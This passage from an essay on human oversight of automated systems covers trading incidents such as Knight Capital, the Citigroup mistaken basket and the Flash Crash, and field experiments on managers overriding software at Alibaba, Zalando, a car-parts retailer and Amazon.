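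Brogaard and colleagues probably have the better evidence that floor traders improved trading in general, but the timing makes any estimate uncertain. The floor closed during one of the most volatile months in stock market history. Hu and Murphy note that NYSE companies may have suffered more from broken supply chains than Nasdaq's technology firms did, so the two groups of stocks might have diverged even if the floor had stayed open. The market makers also kept working from elsewhere, so nobody observed trading without them.

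All of these studies measure the quality of a market, not a firm's ability to oversee its own algorithms. A broker who gets a client a better price at the close may have no idea how an order router works, and a firm with excellent control of its software may do nothing to make closing prices more accurate. The closure is good evidence that a few hundred people still had a useful skill that software had not fully replaced, but it doesn't show whether firms without such people are worse at noticing a fault.

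### What staff at trading firms don't know about their algorithms

The example of the engineers at Goldman suggests that oversight skill may have moved to other people instead of disappearing. The best evidence on this comes from researchers who spent time inside trading firms.

Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, observed five high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast algorithms to make large numbers of small trades. Her visits lasted from a few hours to six weeks, and she also drew on 82 interviews with traders and other people in the industry. In a typical team, a trader devised a strategy and expressed it in mathematical formulas, and developers turned the formulas into code. A separate "risk and capital" team kept orders within price limits, guarded against typing errors, and set the loss at which the system should stop trading. A trader working by hand had to make all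 these judgements himself, whereas at these firms several people made them in advance and the software applied them.

Traders answered Lange's questions with "That I don't know" so often that she at first suspected they were keeping secrets. A lawyer who worked for trading firms told her that the traders might really not know, because many firms divided up the code so that each person saw only part of it. One trader compared building a strategy this way to doing a jigsaw without the picture. A partner at a technology supplier said that in some cases even the head of trading didn't know what an algorithm was doing, only which products it traded.

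Firms limited how much of a strategy each employee could see to stop people from copying their work. The fastest strategies tend to be short and simple, so an employee who knew a whole strategy could easily take it to a competitor. Theft is hard to prove, and by the time a firm proves it, the competitor is already using the code. Firms with more complicated strategies, which are harder to set up elsewhere, sometimes let a whole team see everything. Others gave people access to more of the code the longer they stayed.

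The traders' ignorance of how their algorithms worked is therefore not skill erosion, because their employers had never let them find out. Competition was partly to blame, because it made firms fear theft, not because it rushed them into automating. The effect on oversight could still be serious. If an algorithm starts to go wrong, the trader watching it may have to find the colleague who wrote the relevant part before anyone can diagnose the fault, although dividing the code at least makes it clear who that colleague is.

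Traders may also know more than Lange's interviews suggest. One trader refused to let her see his code while his colleagues were around, although he knew she couldn't read it. He said he didn't want to be seen showing it to her. After the others had gone home, he described in great detail how he had built the whole system. Lange argues that traders' ignorance is partly an act, which they put on because their firms expect it. She also combined material from several firms to protect people's identities, so her account doesn't show how common such ignorance is.

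Other research is mixed. *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* (Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert, 2016) says that operators often "lose grip on their tools", but it is an introduction to other people's studies and doesn't measure this. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* (Beverungen and Lange, 2018) argues that traders develop new kinds of awareness to cope with machines that act faster than conscious thought. It also argues that the algorithms' "stupidity" is one limit on full automation, so people still have something to contribute.

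Machine learning creates a more difficult problem. In a conventional system, somebody wrote each rule, so the staff could in principle work out how the system operates by pooling what they know. Borch's 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which draws on more than a decade of fieldwork, describes firms whose models generate the trading strategies themselves and can be opaque even to their designers. Skilled staff at such a firm can have full access to the code and still be unable to explain why the system bought a particular contract.

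### How Tyler Capital handled a loss of monitoring

Tyler Capital, a London firm with a staff of about 50, has traded only by machine learning since 2014. It trades its own money at high speed, mostly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Min and Borch interviewed 18 of its people, visited three times over a year and a half, and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports. They could compare the firm with the rest of the industry because they and their colleagues had conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions.

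Tyler Capital relied on a network provider with two high-speed cables under the Atlantic. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both, even though the provider had placed them far apart so that one accident wouldn't cut them both.

The trading system kept running because it was on a server in the CME's data centre near Chicago, but the staff in London had lost their fast connection to it and could no longer closely monitor the orders it was placing. An automatic alert notified them, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He worked with the firm's network engineers, the cable provider and the CME to find the cause and judge how much it mattered. He also switched on a manual monitoring tool the CME provided.

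The tool worked but was slightly slower than the lost connection, so the head of trading pressed the kill switch. Within about 30 minutes of the alert, the firm had withdrawn completely from the market, with no sign that the algorithm was doing anything wrong. Min and Borch say that trading firms routinely use the kill switch when they face excessive losses, but Tyler Capital used it because it could no longer watch its system properly.

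The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the whole system, reconciled every order, and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. Afterwards they reviewed the cause of the outage and their own response.

Half an hour is a long time in automated trading. Min and Borch point out that Knight Capital ruined itself in only 45 minutes, and they conclude that good human procedures need automatic controls to back them up. They also think most firms would have reacted much faster to a fault in the trading itself. Tyler Capital was not losing money, so its staff had time to consider whether slower monitoring was acceptable. The incident is better evidence of the firm's judgement, and of the head of trading's authority to stop a profitable system, than of how fast the firm could react in an emergency.

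The staff had to understand a network failure, know what they could no longer see, and decide whether that was acceptable. Nobody had to explain the machine-learning model's decisions or trade futures by hand. The head of trading led the response, not the firm's machine-learning experts.

In the autumn of 2018 the firm hired a leading US law firm to simulate a much worse event, in which several failures coincided and the trading system's strategies interacted disastrously. In the simulation, the system built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was defective. The engineers had to loosen some of the controls because the system was "not actually allowed" to do what the scenario required. The lawyers then held a mock litigation and asked the sort of questions regulators would ask after a real disaster.

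The law firm judged the protections around the system to be "extremely strong", and Tyler Capital then formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures. An exercise like this can find weaknesses that don't show up in normal operation. But Tyler Capital was paying the law firm, and the exercise tested the system's safeguards and Tyler Capital's ability to account for them, not how quickly staff could diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

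Min and Borch think Tyler Capital has probably gone further than most trading firms in copying *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which operate risky technology for long periods with few accidents. These organisations look hard for small failures, resist easy explanations, and let the people with the most relevant expertise take the lead. Tyler Capital's managers saw the firm as a leader in managing risk and hoped to set a standard for the industry, which may be why they let Min and Borch name it. Min and Borch compared what different people told them with the internal documents and concluded that the firm's commitment was genuine.

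Most high-reliability organisations are public bodies with few or no competitors, so they can spend money on caution without losing business. Tyler Capital was similarly cautious in a very competitive market. Min and Borch suggest that small firms like this have a strong reason to be careful because the owners' own money is at stake. Tyler Capital may not be typical, but it shows that competition doesn't always force firms to neglect oversight.

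### Which skills disappeared, moved or were new

The skill that most clearly disappeared was floor traders' sense of who was buying and selling, and why. Banks and brokers lost much of it when the traders left. Even veterans who returned would find it hard to use, because an electronic market hides the faces and voices they used to read. Months of practice wouldn't restore it, so it doesn't fit the usual pattern of a skill that fades through lack of use.

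Another reason some of the specialists' work has disappeared is that many of their successors don't have to do it. According to Min and Borch, the standard agreement for derivatives market makers at the London Stock Exchange requires them to be in the market for only half of a normal trading day. A market maker that withdraws when prices are plunging may be able to trade but prefer not to.

Judgements about prices, order sizes and acceptable losses mostly moved to quantitative traders and developers, who now build them into strategies, and to risk staff, who build them into limits. This may well be an improvement for routine errors, since fatigue and panic don't affect an automatic limit. But a firm then depends on people to set the limits sensibly and update them when the market changes, and these people get less practice than floor traders did at making such decisions during a crisis.

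Tracing a fault through code and networks is a new skill, and so is deciding when monitoring has become too poor for trading to continue. A firm that lacks these skills may never have built them, or may have lost them when an engineer resigned.

Trading firms may have lost most by no longer having one person who understood both the trades and the market. A trader who bought and sold by hand knew what he was doing and why, because he had made each decision himself, and he could also sense whether the market was behaving strangely. In a firm that divides its knowledge, one person may understand the market, another the code and a third the risk limits. They can probably diagnose a fault together, but they have to talk first, and the algorithm may still be trading while they do.

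## Why could trading firms not stop their own systems in time?

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes looking for a fault in their order router while it went on trading. The firm lost over $460 million, which wiped out its capital, and a rival, GETCO, later took it over. Knight had handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and its systems had been far ahead of most competitors', according to *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017).

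### How Knight's router went wrong

Knight's router, SMARS, had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Because of this change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

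The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new scheme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight's code for the scheme was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July staff copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. A flagged order would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

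The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight began to process orders for pre-market trading. By 9:30 an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. According to the SEC, nobody used them to diagnose the fault later that morning either.

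When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly and the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. Over 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

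### What Knight's staff saw and did

Senior staff noticed at the opening that something was wrong. Positions were building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The account received trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell which system was causing the buildup.

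Staff monitored risk on a screen called PMON, which relied entirely on people to notice problems. It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Better figures might not have helped much, though, because staff could already see a problem but didn't know what was causing it or what they were supposed to do about it.

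Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This was a reasonable guess, because Knight was using the code for the first time that day and undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault. But removing the code left Power Peg to handle flagged orders on those servers too, so the fault spread to all eight.

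Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market, even without understanding Power Peg. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do so. Without it they had some reason to hesitate, because SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have interrupted many unrelated orders. If the losses grew at a steady rate, which is only a rough assumption, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million, which Knight might well have survived.

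### Whether Knight had lost a skill

Programmers at Knight must once have known what Power Peg did and what switched it on. By 2012 the people handling the incident apparently did not, because they removed the new code. Knight had lost useful knowledge and the loss made the outcome worse, which meets two of the four conditions for a skill lost to competition. But automation had not deprived anyone of practice. Knight had stopped using Power Peg without removing it, and people then forgot how it worked. The SEC does not report whether the original programmers had left.

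There is even less evidence that Knight's staff had once been good at stopping a runaway system. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of Knight's desks mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, which lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. This looks more like a firm that had never been careful enough about such faults than one that was getting worse.

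The SEC was investigating whether Knight had broken a rule on controls, so it had little reason to record how experienced the staff were or how well their predecessors had coped. Knight also settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Knight could have lost oversight skill without the SEC's order mentioning it.

There is also little evidence on competition. The SEC approved the exchange's scheme on 3 July, which left firms only four weeks before the launch. The SEC doesn't blame a rush to be ready on the first day. Such a rush might explain the missed server, but not why Power Peg had been left on the servers for nine years.

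The SEC listed several simple measures that could have prevented the disaster, such as having a second technician check the servers, retesting Power Peg in 2005, and including the e-mails in Knight's monitoring. An automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving SMARS would presumably have caught the fault quickly. Knight knew how to build automatic controls, because one of its trading groups had one that stopped certain strategies once they reached a set limit. But its compliance reviews mostly checked that existing controls worked, and did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight's main problem was a lack of controls and instructions, and its forgotten code made the consequences worse. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the US market access rule.

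### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup had many more checks than Knight, including two teams to monitor its algorithms, but on 2 May 2022 a typing error got through. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. This created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

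The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that was supposed to multiply the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

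At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, but most were for *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a warning at the bottom about the basket's total value gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second box that displayed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

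The table shows what Citigroup's automatic controls did with the 349 orders.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6bn |

The algorithm was also designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented all of these sales. Citigroup had used one on the equivalent desk in New York since 2013 but had never introduced it in London.

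The monitoring teams did worse than the blocks. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that mostly looked after outside clients' orders. Within six seconds, the monitoring tool showed 284 alerts about very large orders, all from one trader. The covering desk did not pass them on, and instead rang other desks and read newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

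At 9:07 the trader noticed the mistake on a risk screen, which showed a fast-changing position of minus $800 million instead of the plus $1.075 billion expected from the client's trade. The trader, who knew what the position should be, had spotted a problem that two monitoring teams had missed despite hundreds of alerts. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and about three more minutes.

Yet the same trader had just dismissed 711 warnings. Both regulators criticised the design of the pop-up, and Citigroup's traders had probably grown used to ignoring it. In November 2020 a trader on the desk closed a similar pop-up that contained a relevant warning, and explained that such pop-ups often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors found the same year that managers in a related part of the business didn't monitor whether traders were right to override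 soft blocks. The 2022 trader evidently had the skill to recognise an absurd position, so a clearer warning might have been enough.

The FCA found that Citigroup's monitoring desk was understaffed, that one job there had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it, and that the region had too few people with the necessary skills and experience. This comes closer to a shortage of oversight skill than anything in the SEC's account of Knight. But automation created the job of watching an algorithm's alerts, and the FCA didn't find that Citigroup had once had enough people with these skills or that automation had made them worse at their work.

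Citigroup had a fault much more like Knight's in May 2021, when its router sent over a million orders for a single client's order, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. A software bug had disabled the duplicate-order check four months earlier, so the staff monitoring the router received no alert. An IT team got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the client's order by hand 18 minutes after the exchange noticed the problem.

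Regulators rarely publish this much detail about an incident. The Citigroup case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Neither British regulator was looking at whether staff had lost skills.

### Normal accidents and the 2010 Flash Crash

Some researchers think accidents like these are unavoidable, however skilled the staff are. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this view, known as *normal accident theory*, from a study of the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Min and Borch apply it to trading.

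Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to large accidents. *Complex interactions* are unplanned sequences of events that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that one part's output feeds straight into the next, leaving people little time or room to intervene. An accident in such a system is "normal" because it follows from how the system works, often without anyone making a mistake. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

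Min and Borch's main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost $1 trillion in value in under half an hour, mostly within five minutes, and then rebounded. Lo reports that Accenture's shares briefly traded at a penny and Apple's at $100,000. In the official account, a mutual fund's algorithm was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Fast trading algorithms treated the selling as a sign that prices would fall further and sold too, which pushed prices down and set off more selling.

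Researchers disagree about parts of this story. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records from the futures market, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the pressure that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. Neither the analysis nor the accusation identifies a single firm whose staff could have prevented the crash by watching their own system more carefully.

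Firms' automatic safeguards also made the fall worse. Trading firms get prices directly from each exchange, and many check them against a slower public feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were only about 0.008 seconds late, but for several stocks its data reached the public feed more than 20 seconds late on average. Many firms' systems detected the mismatch and automatically stopped trading. Each firm was right to do this, since trading on wrong prices can be ruinous. But when many firms withdrew at once, there were fewer buyers and prices fell further.

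Automatic stop-loss orders can have a similar effect. One firm's system sells to limit its losses, the sale lowers the price, and that triggers another firm's stop-loss order. The official investigators thought the pauses over faulty data did not play a dominant role in the crash, but later research that Min and Borch cite found the data problem critical. It seems fairly clear that the pauses made the crash worse, but not by how much.

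The fall ended with another automatic pause, when the exchange operator CME Group stopped trading in the whole futures market for five seconds. Prices then rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in three minutes. A pause by the exchange stops the selling as well as the buying, whereas a firm that pauses alone leaves a falling market with one fewer buyer. After the crash, US exchanges introduced new trading pauses. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that these tended to interrupt price trends and help the market find the right price, but did not calm it down.

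Perrow's theory explains the Flash Crash well. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read an alert, and no trader at one firm could have seen how thousands of others' algorithms would react. People may still have helped a little. Min and Borch cite MacKenzie's report that specialists still working on the New York Stock Exchange's floor curtailed some of the turmoil. But the specialists had to keep trading when prices fell, so they may have helped as much because of that duty as because of their skill.

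The theory fits Knight less well. As Perrow would predict, the reused flag, the moved counter and the missed server interacted in a way nobody foresaw, and the attempted repair made things worse. But Knight's router ran for 45 minutes. Although nobody could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the losses of the first few seconds, a person with clear instructions could have prevented most of the rest. Citigroup's algorithm worked slowly enough for the trader to cancel nearly all the basket.

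### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, the model for Tyler Capital's precautions, argue that good management can prevent most accidents even with dangerous technology. According to Min and Borch, staff at these organisations look for small failures, distrust easy explanations, defer to expertise, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from trouble.

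Knight did badly on most of these. Its staff ignored 97 small signs of failure, and the firm learned little from the loss of October 2011. The technology team acted on the simple explanation that the new code was to blame. But important warnings are easy to pick out afterwards. The SEC doesn't report how many other automatic e-mails Knight's staff received that morning. If there were thousands, even a careful firm might have missed these 97.

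Even with good habits, Tyler Capital needed almost half an hour to withdraw from the market. Min and Borch quote Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, on a more basic difficulty. The people who make an organisation reliable are not present while a fully autonomous system operates, so the system itself has to be reliable.

One firm's good habits also cannot protect the whole market, since a careful firm would program the same kind of pauses that worsened the Flash Crash. Min and Borch therefore want trading firms to adopt these habits, but they also want market-wide rules, such as an obligation on market makers to keep trading in turbulent periods. This seems only partly right to me for a fault like Knight's, because an obligation to keep trading could conflict with the need to shut down.

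 Such a rule would need an exception for a firm whose own system is faulty.

Nuclear engineers deal with the problem of speed by automating the decision to shut down. Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012) explain in *Computer trading and systemic risk* that a reactor's protection system can override every other system and force a shutdown. Needless shutdowns are expensive and can be dangerous, so engineers set targets both for how often the protection system may fail when needed and for how often it may act without cause, such as once in ten years. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no equivalent formal targets for the controls in financial markets. At Knight, the staff had to weigh the consequences of disconnecting SMARS while it was making about 1,500 trades a second.

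Bloomfield and Wetherilt would leave people the work they are good at, understanding and adapting a system. For a trading firm, that includes keeping automatic limits sensible and making sure they still work. Citigroup did this badly. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, it raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken basket trade more than two years later. In another part of the business, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they didn't know they needed. The speed of trading doesn't explain these failures, because staff had months to notice them.

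## Do warehouse and retail staff still override the software well?

Warehouse and retail staff usually have more time than traders to disagree with their software, and they often do. Their overrides are also easier to study, because a firm can randomly carry out some and block others, then compare the profits. In the main experiments of this kind, overrides on average lowered profit or made no clear difference, but some raised it a great deal.

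### Why staff disagree with the software

Replenishment and pricing systems work from recorded data, and staff sometimes know things that nobody has recorded. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) gives an example from an American car-parts retailer. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the retailer has little sales history for the newest parts. But the manufacturers can see what dealers are ordering, and the retailer's buyers apparently ask them all the time.

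Warehouse staff may also know that the records are wrong. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years and interviewed 16 of them. They found discrepancies between the work Amazon's tracking system recorded and the work people had actually done, and people had to sort these out. If a staffing program plans the next hour from records like these, a supervisor on the floor may be the first to see that the plan makes no sense.

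Many overrides have little to do with better information, though. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic reordering, found that store managers kept postponing orders the software recommended and rushing to place orders it did not recommend. The researchers suspected behavioural biases. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, found that managers could improve on the software's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but that their overrides could do harm when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

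### Alibaba's packers and the bigger box

At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, packers get instructions from software on which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a bigger box. This slowed packing and used more material.

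The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a winter coat will squash flat and fit into a smaller box. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. Seven awkward items may fit into the recommended box in only one arrangement, and a packer in a hurry may use a bigger box instead of working out that arrangement.

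The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a bigger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a two-week experiment in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Sun and colleagues report that workers deviated from the instructions on 24.5% of targeted packages, down from 30.1%, and that the average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

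The researchers got this result by changing the software to allow for what packers were going to do anyway, without making the packers more skilled or more obedient. A firm therefore can't use its override rate to measure its staff's skill. The rate may fall because the instructions have become easier to follow, or because people have stopped thinking about them. Judgement is also unusually easy to keep in packing, because the worker finds out within a minute whether the items fit.

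### Car parts: good on new products, bad on old ones

Deciding which parts a shop should stock is much harder, and the results take months to appear. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at the car-parts retailer whose buyers talk to manufacturers. The retailer had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged weak sellers for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept those parts in stock.

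In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, which the researchers chose at random. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range, but raised it for new parts whose sales were still growing, by more than 23% according to George Mason University.

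A conversation with a supplier is most useful for a new part, because past sales are little help in predicting demand for it. Software can analyse a part's ten-year sales record store by store, but a buyer can't, probably in large part because of the scale. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer with nearly half a million parts and thousands of stores, each with room for about 25,000 parts on average. Only a handful of managers there are allowed to override the software.

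The buyers in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment evidently had valuable knowledge, but they did not know when it was good enough to overrule the tool. If they had overridden it only for new parts, they would have earned more than the tool would have alone, and more than they actually did. Knowing when to override also matters for oversight, because if someone rejects half of a system's recommendations, their objection to a real fault will not stand out.

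### Zalando's discounts

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets algorithms set most of its prices. The algorithms forecast demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then choose the discounts that should earn the most profit within certain limits. Category managers can override the resulting prices, but only to lower them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that these overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

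A category manager follows one part of the market, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may notice a trend that is hard to turn into data. But the average category contains about 39,000 products. Category managers also propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. Separate pricing managers approve the discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounting suits the country, so nobody reviews the individual prices.

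The researchers ran two experiments in which they blocked overrides for a random group of products. Using one of Zalando's own forecasts, they ranked the overrides by how the manager's price would affect the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered only the worse half of this ranking, about 32,900 products in 12 countries, without the category managers' knowledge. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and the researchers blocked both good and bad overrides.

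The table shows how blocking changed the results for products whose prices managers had tried to override.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half only | +30% | −65% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −27% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −50% | −32% |

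The 237% looks dramatic because it is relative to a small starting profit. With the managers' discounts, one half of the products in that experiment were losing money on average. The second experiment is closer to Zalando's normal business, and there the managers did no clear harm overall. Blocking their better overrides cut profit by about a third.

Fashion retailers also use discounts to clear stock before the season ends. A price cut that loses money this fortnight may prevent a bigger loss two months later, and neither experiment ran long enough to measure this. The first experiment may therefore overstate the damage the managers did.

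Zalando's forecasts could identify the managers' good discounts in advance, which is a little odd because one would expect the algorithm to have chosen those discounts itself. Huelden and colleagues think it didn't because of limits on the algorithm, such as a maximum weekly price change. Zalando imposes these limits because forecasts can be badly wrong, but it lets managers exceed them. If this explanation is right, part of the managers' contribution was a second opinion that made it safer to take a risk. That opinion is useful only while managers can still form it independently of the software.

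People can also apply the right knowledge inconsistently. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at an aluminium supplier set prices, then showed the salespeople what their own model would charge. Profit on those quotes rose by 11% compared with a control group, although the models lacked some of the information the salespeople had. In most cases the models did better because they were consistent. Some overrides that look like a loss of skill may be ordinary inconsistency that existed before the software.

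### Amazon's plan for "hard enforcement"

Amazon has spent more than a decade moving staffing decisions from warehouse managers to software. Managers used to rely on a spreadsheet and intuition to decide how many people each station needed. In about 2014, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2021), the company began flying people who were good at this to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. An early version recommended assigning half an employee to each of two stations.

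In spring 2019, Amazon executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, software that moved workers between stations. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were mostly supposed to leave it alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, said the early message was that managers should "let the train run into the wall" so that people could learn from the crash. He found this hard to accept because his team would have done better than the software. At first AutoFlow sent workers to new stations in response to small changes in demand, then sent them back a couple of hours later, but it improved with time. Amazon also moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona, where staff could watch several warehouses at once.

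On 18 June 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing a newer system, Full Facility Load Balancing. It recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers between jobs, according to AI Brief's summary of the report, *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal planning documents included an estimate that it could save nearly 7 million hours of work and $193 million a year. Amazon said these figures were hypothetical.

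A second Business Insider report, published in July and based on internal documents and Slack messages, described managers who ignored the software's recommendations, found ways around them, or asked engineers to switch the controls off. Some complained that the software overreacted to brief lulls and took people away from urgent work, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was far better at a job called "chasing" than a small woman of 67.

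*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), IT之家's longer Chinese summary of the same report, says some managers also wanted to keep extra workers in their own areas to protect their output. Amazon's documents stated that some warehouses had too many staff and hid hours by editing time records. A manager who keeps ten spare workers because a late lorry is about to arrive is using local knowledge. The software would register the same override if the manager kept them every day to make the area's figures look good, even though that would help the manager and probably cost the company money.

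Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone would not change what managers did. They wrote in one document that "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and the company's measures of success for the year included fewer manual changes to staffing. That measure counts even a correct override as a failure. The planners also argued that Amazon couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy unless managers followed its recommendations. This is partly right, because if managers keep changing the plan, nobody finds out how the original would have worked. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, it can't learn how well the managers' changes would have worked. It could measure both by enforcing the plan at randomly chosen times or sites, much as the car-parts retailer did.

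Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. It said it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites. It said the tools gave managers better information without replacing their judgement, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the complaints came from a few managers and did not reflect the current system.

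Both accounts could be true, since managers may have the final say in a pilot while planners intend to restrict it later. Business Insider's reports are good evidence of what some people at Amazon wanted, but they aren't evidence that the company has enforced the software's decisions across its warehouses. In one exchange, a manager asked for the controls to be turned off immediately, and within minutes a product manager agreed to switch enforcement off temporarily. Managers could still get the system stopped at that point, but they needed someone else's help. The reports include no figures on whether the managers' staffing decisions were better than the software's.

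### The case for removing overrides, and what it could cost

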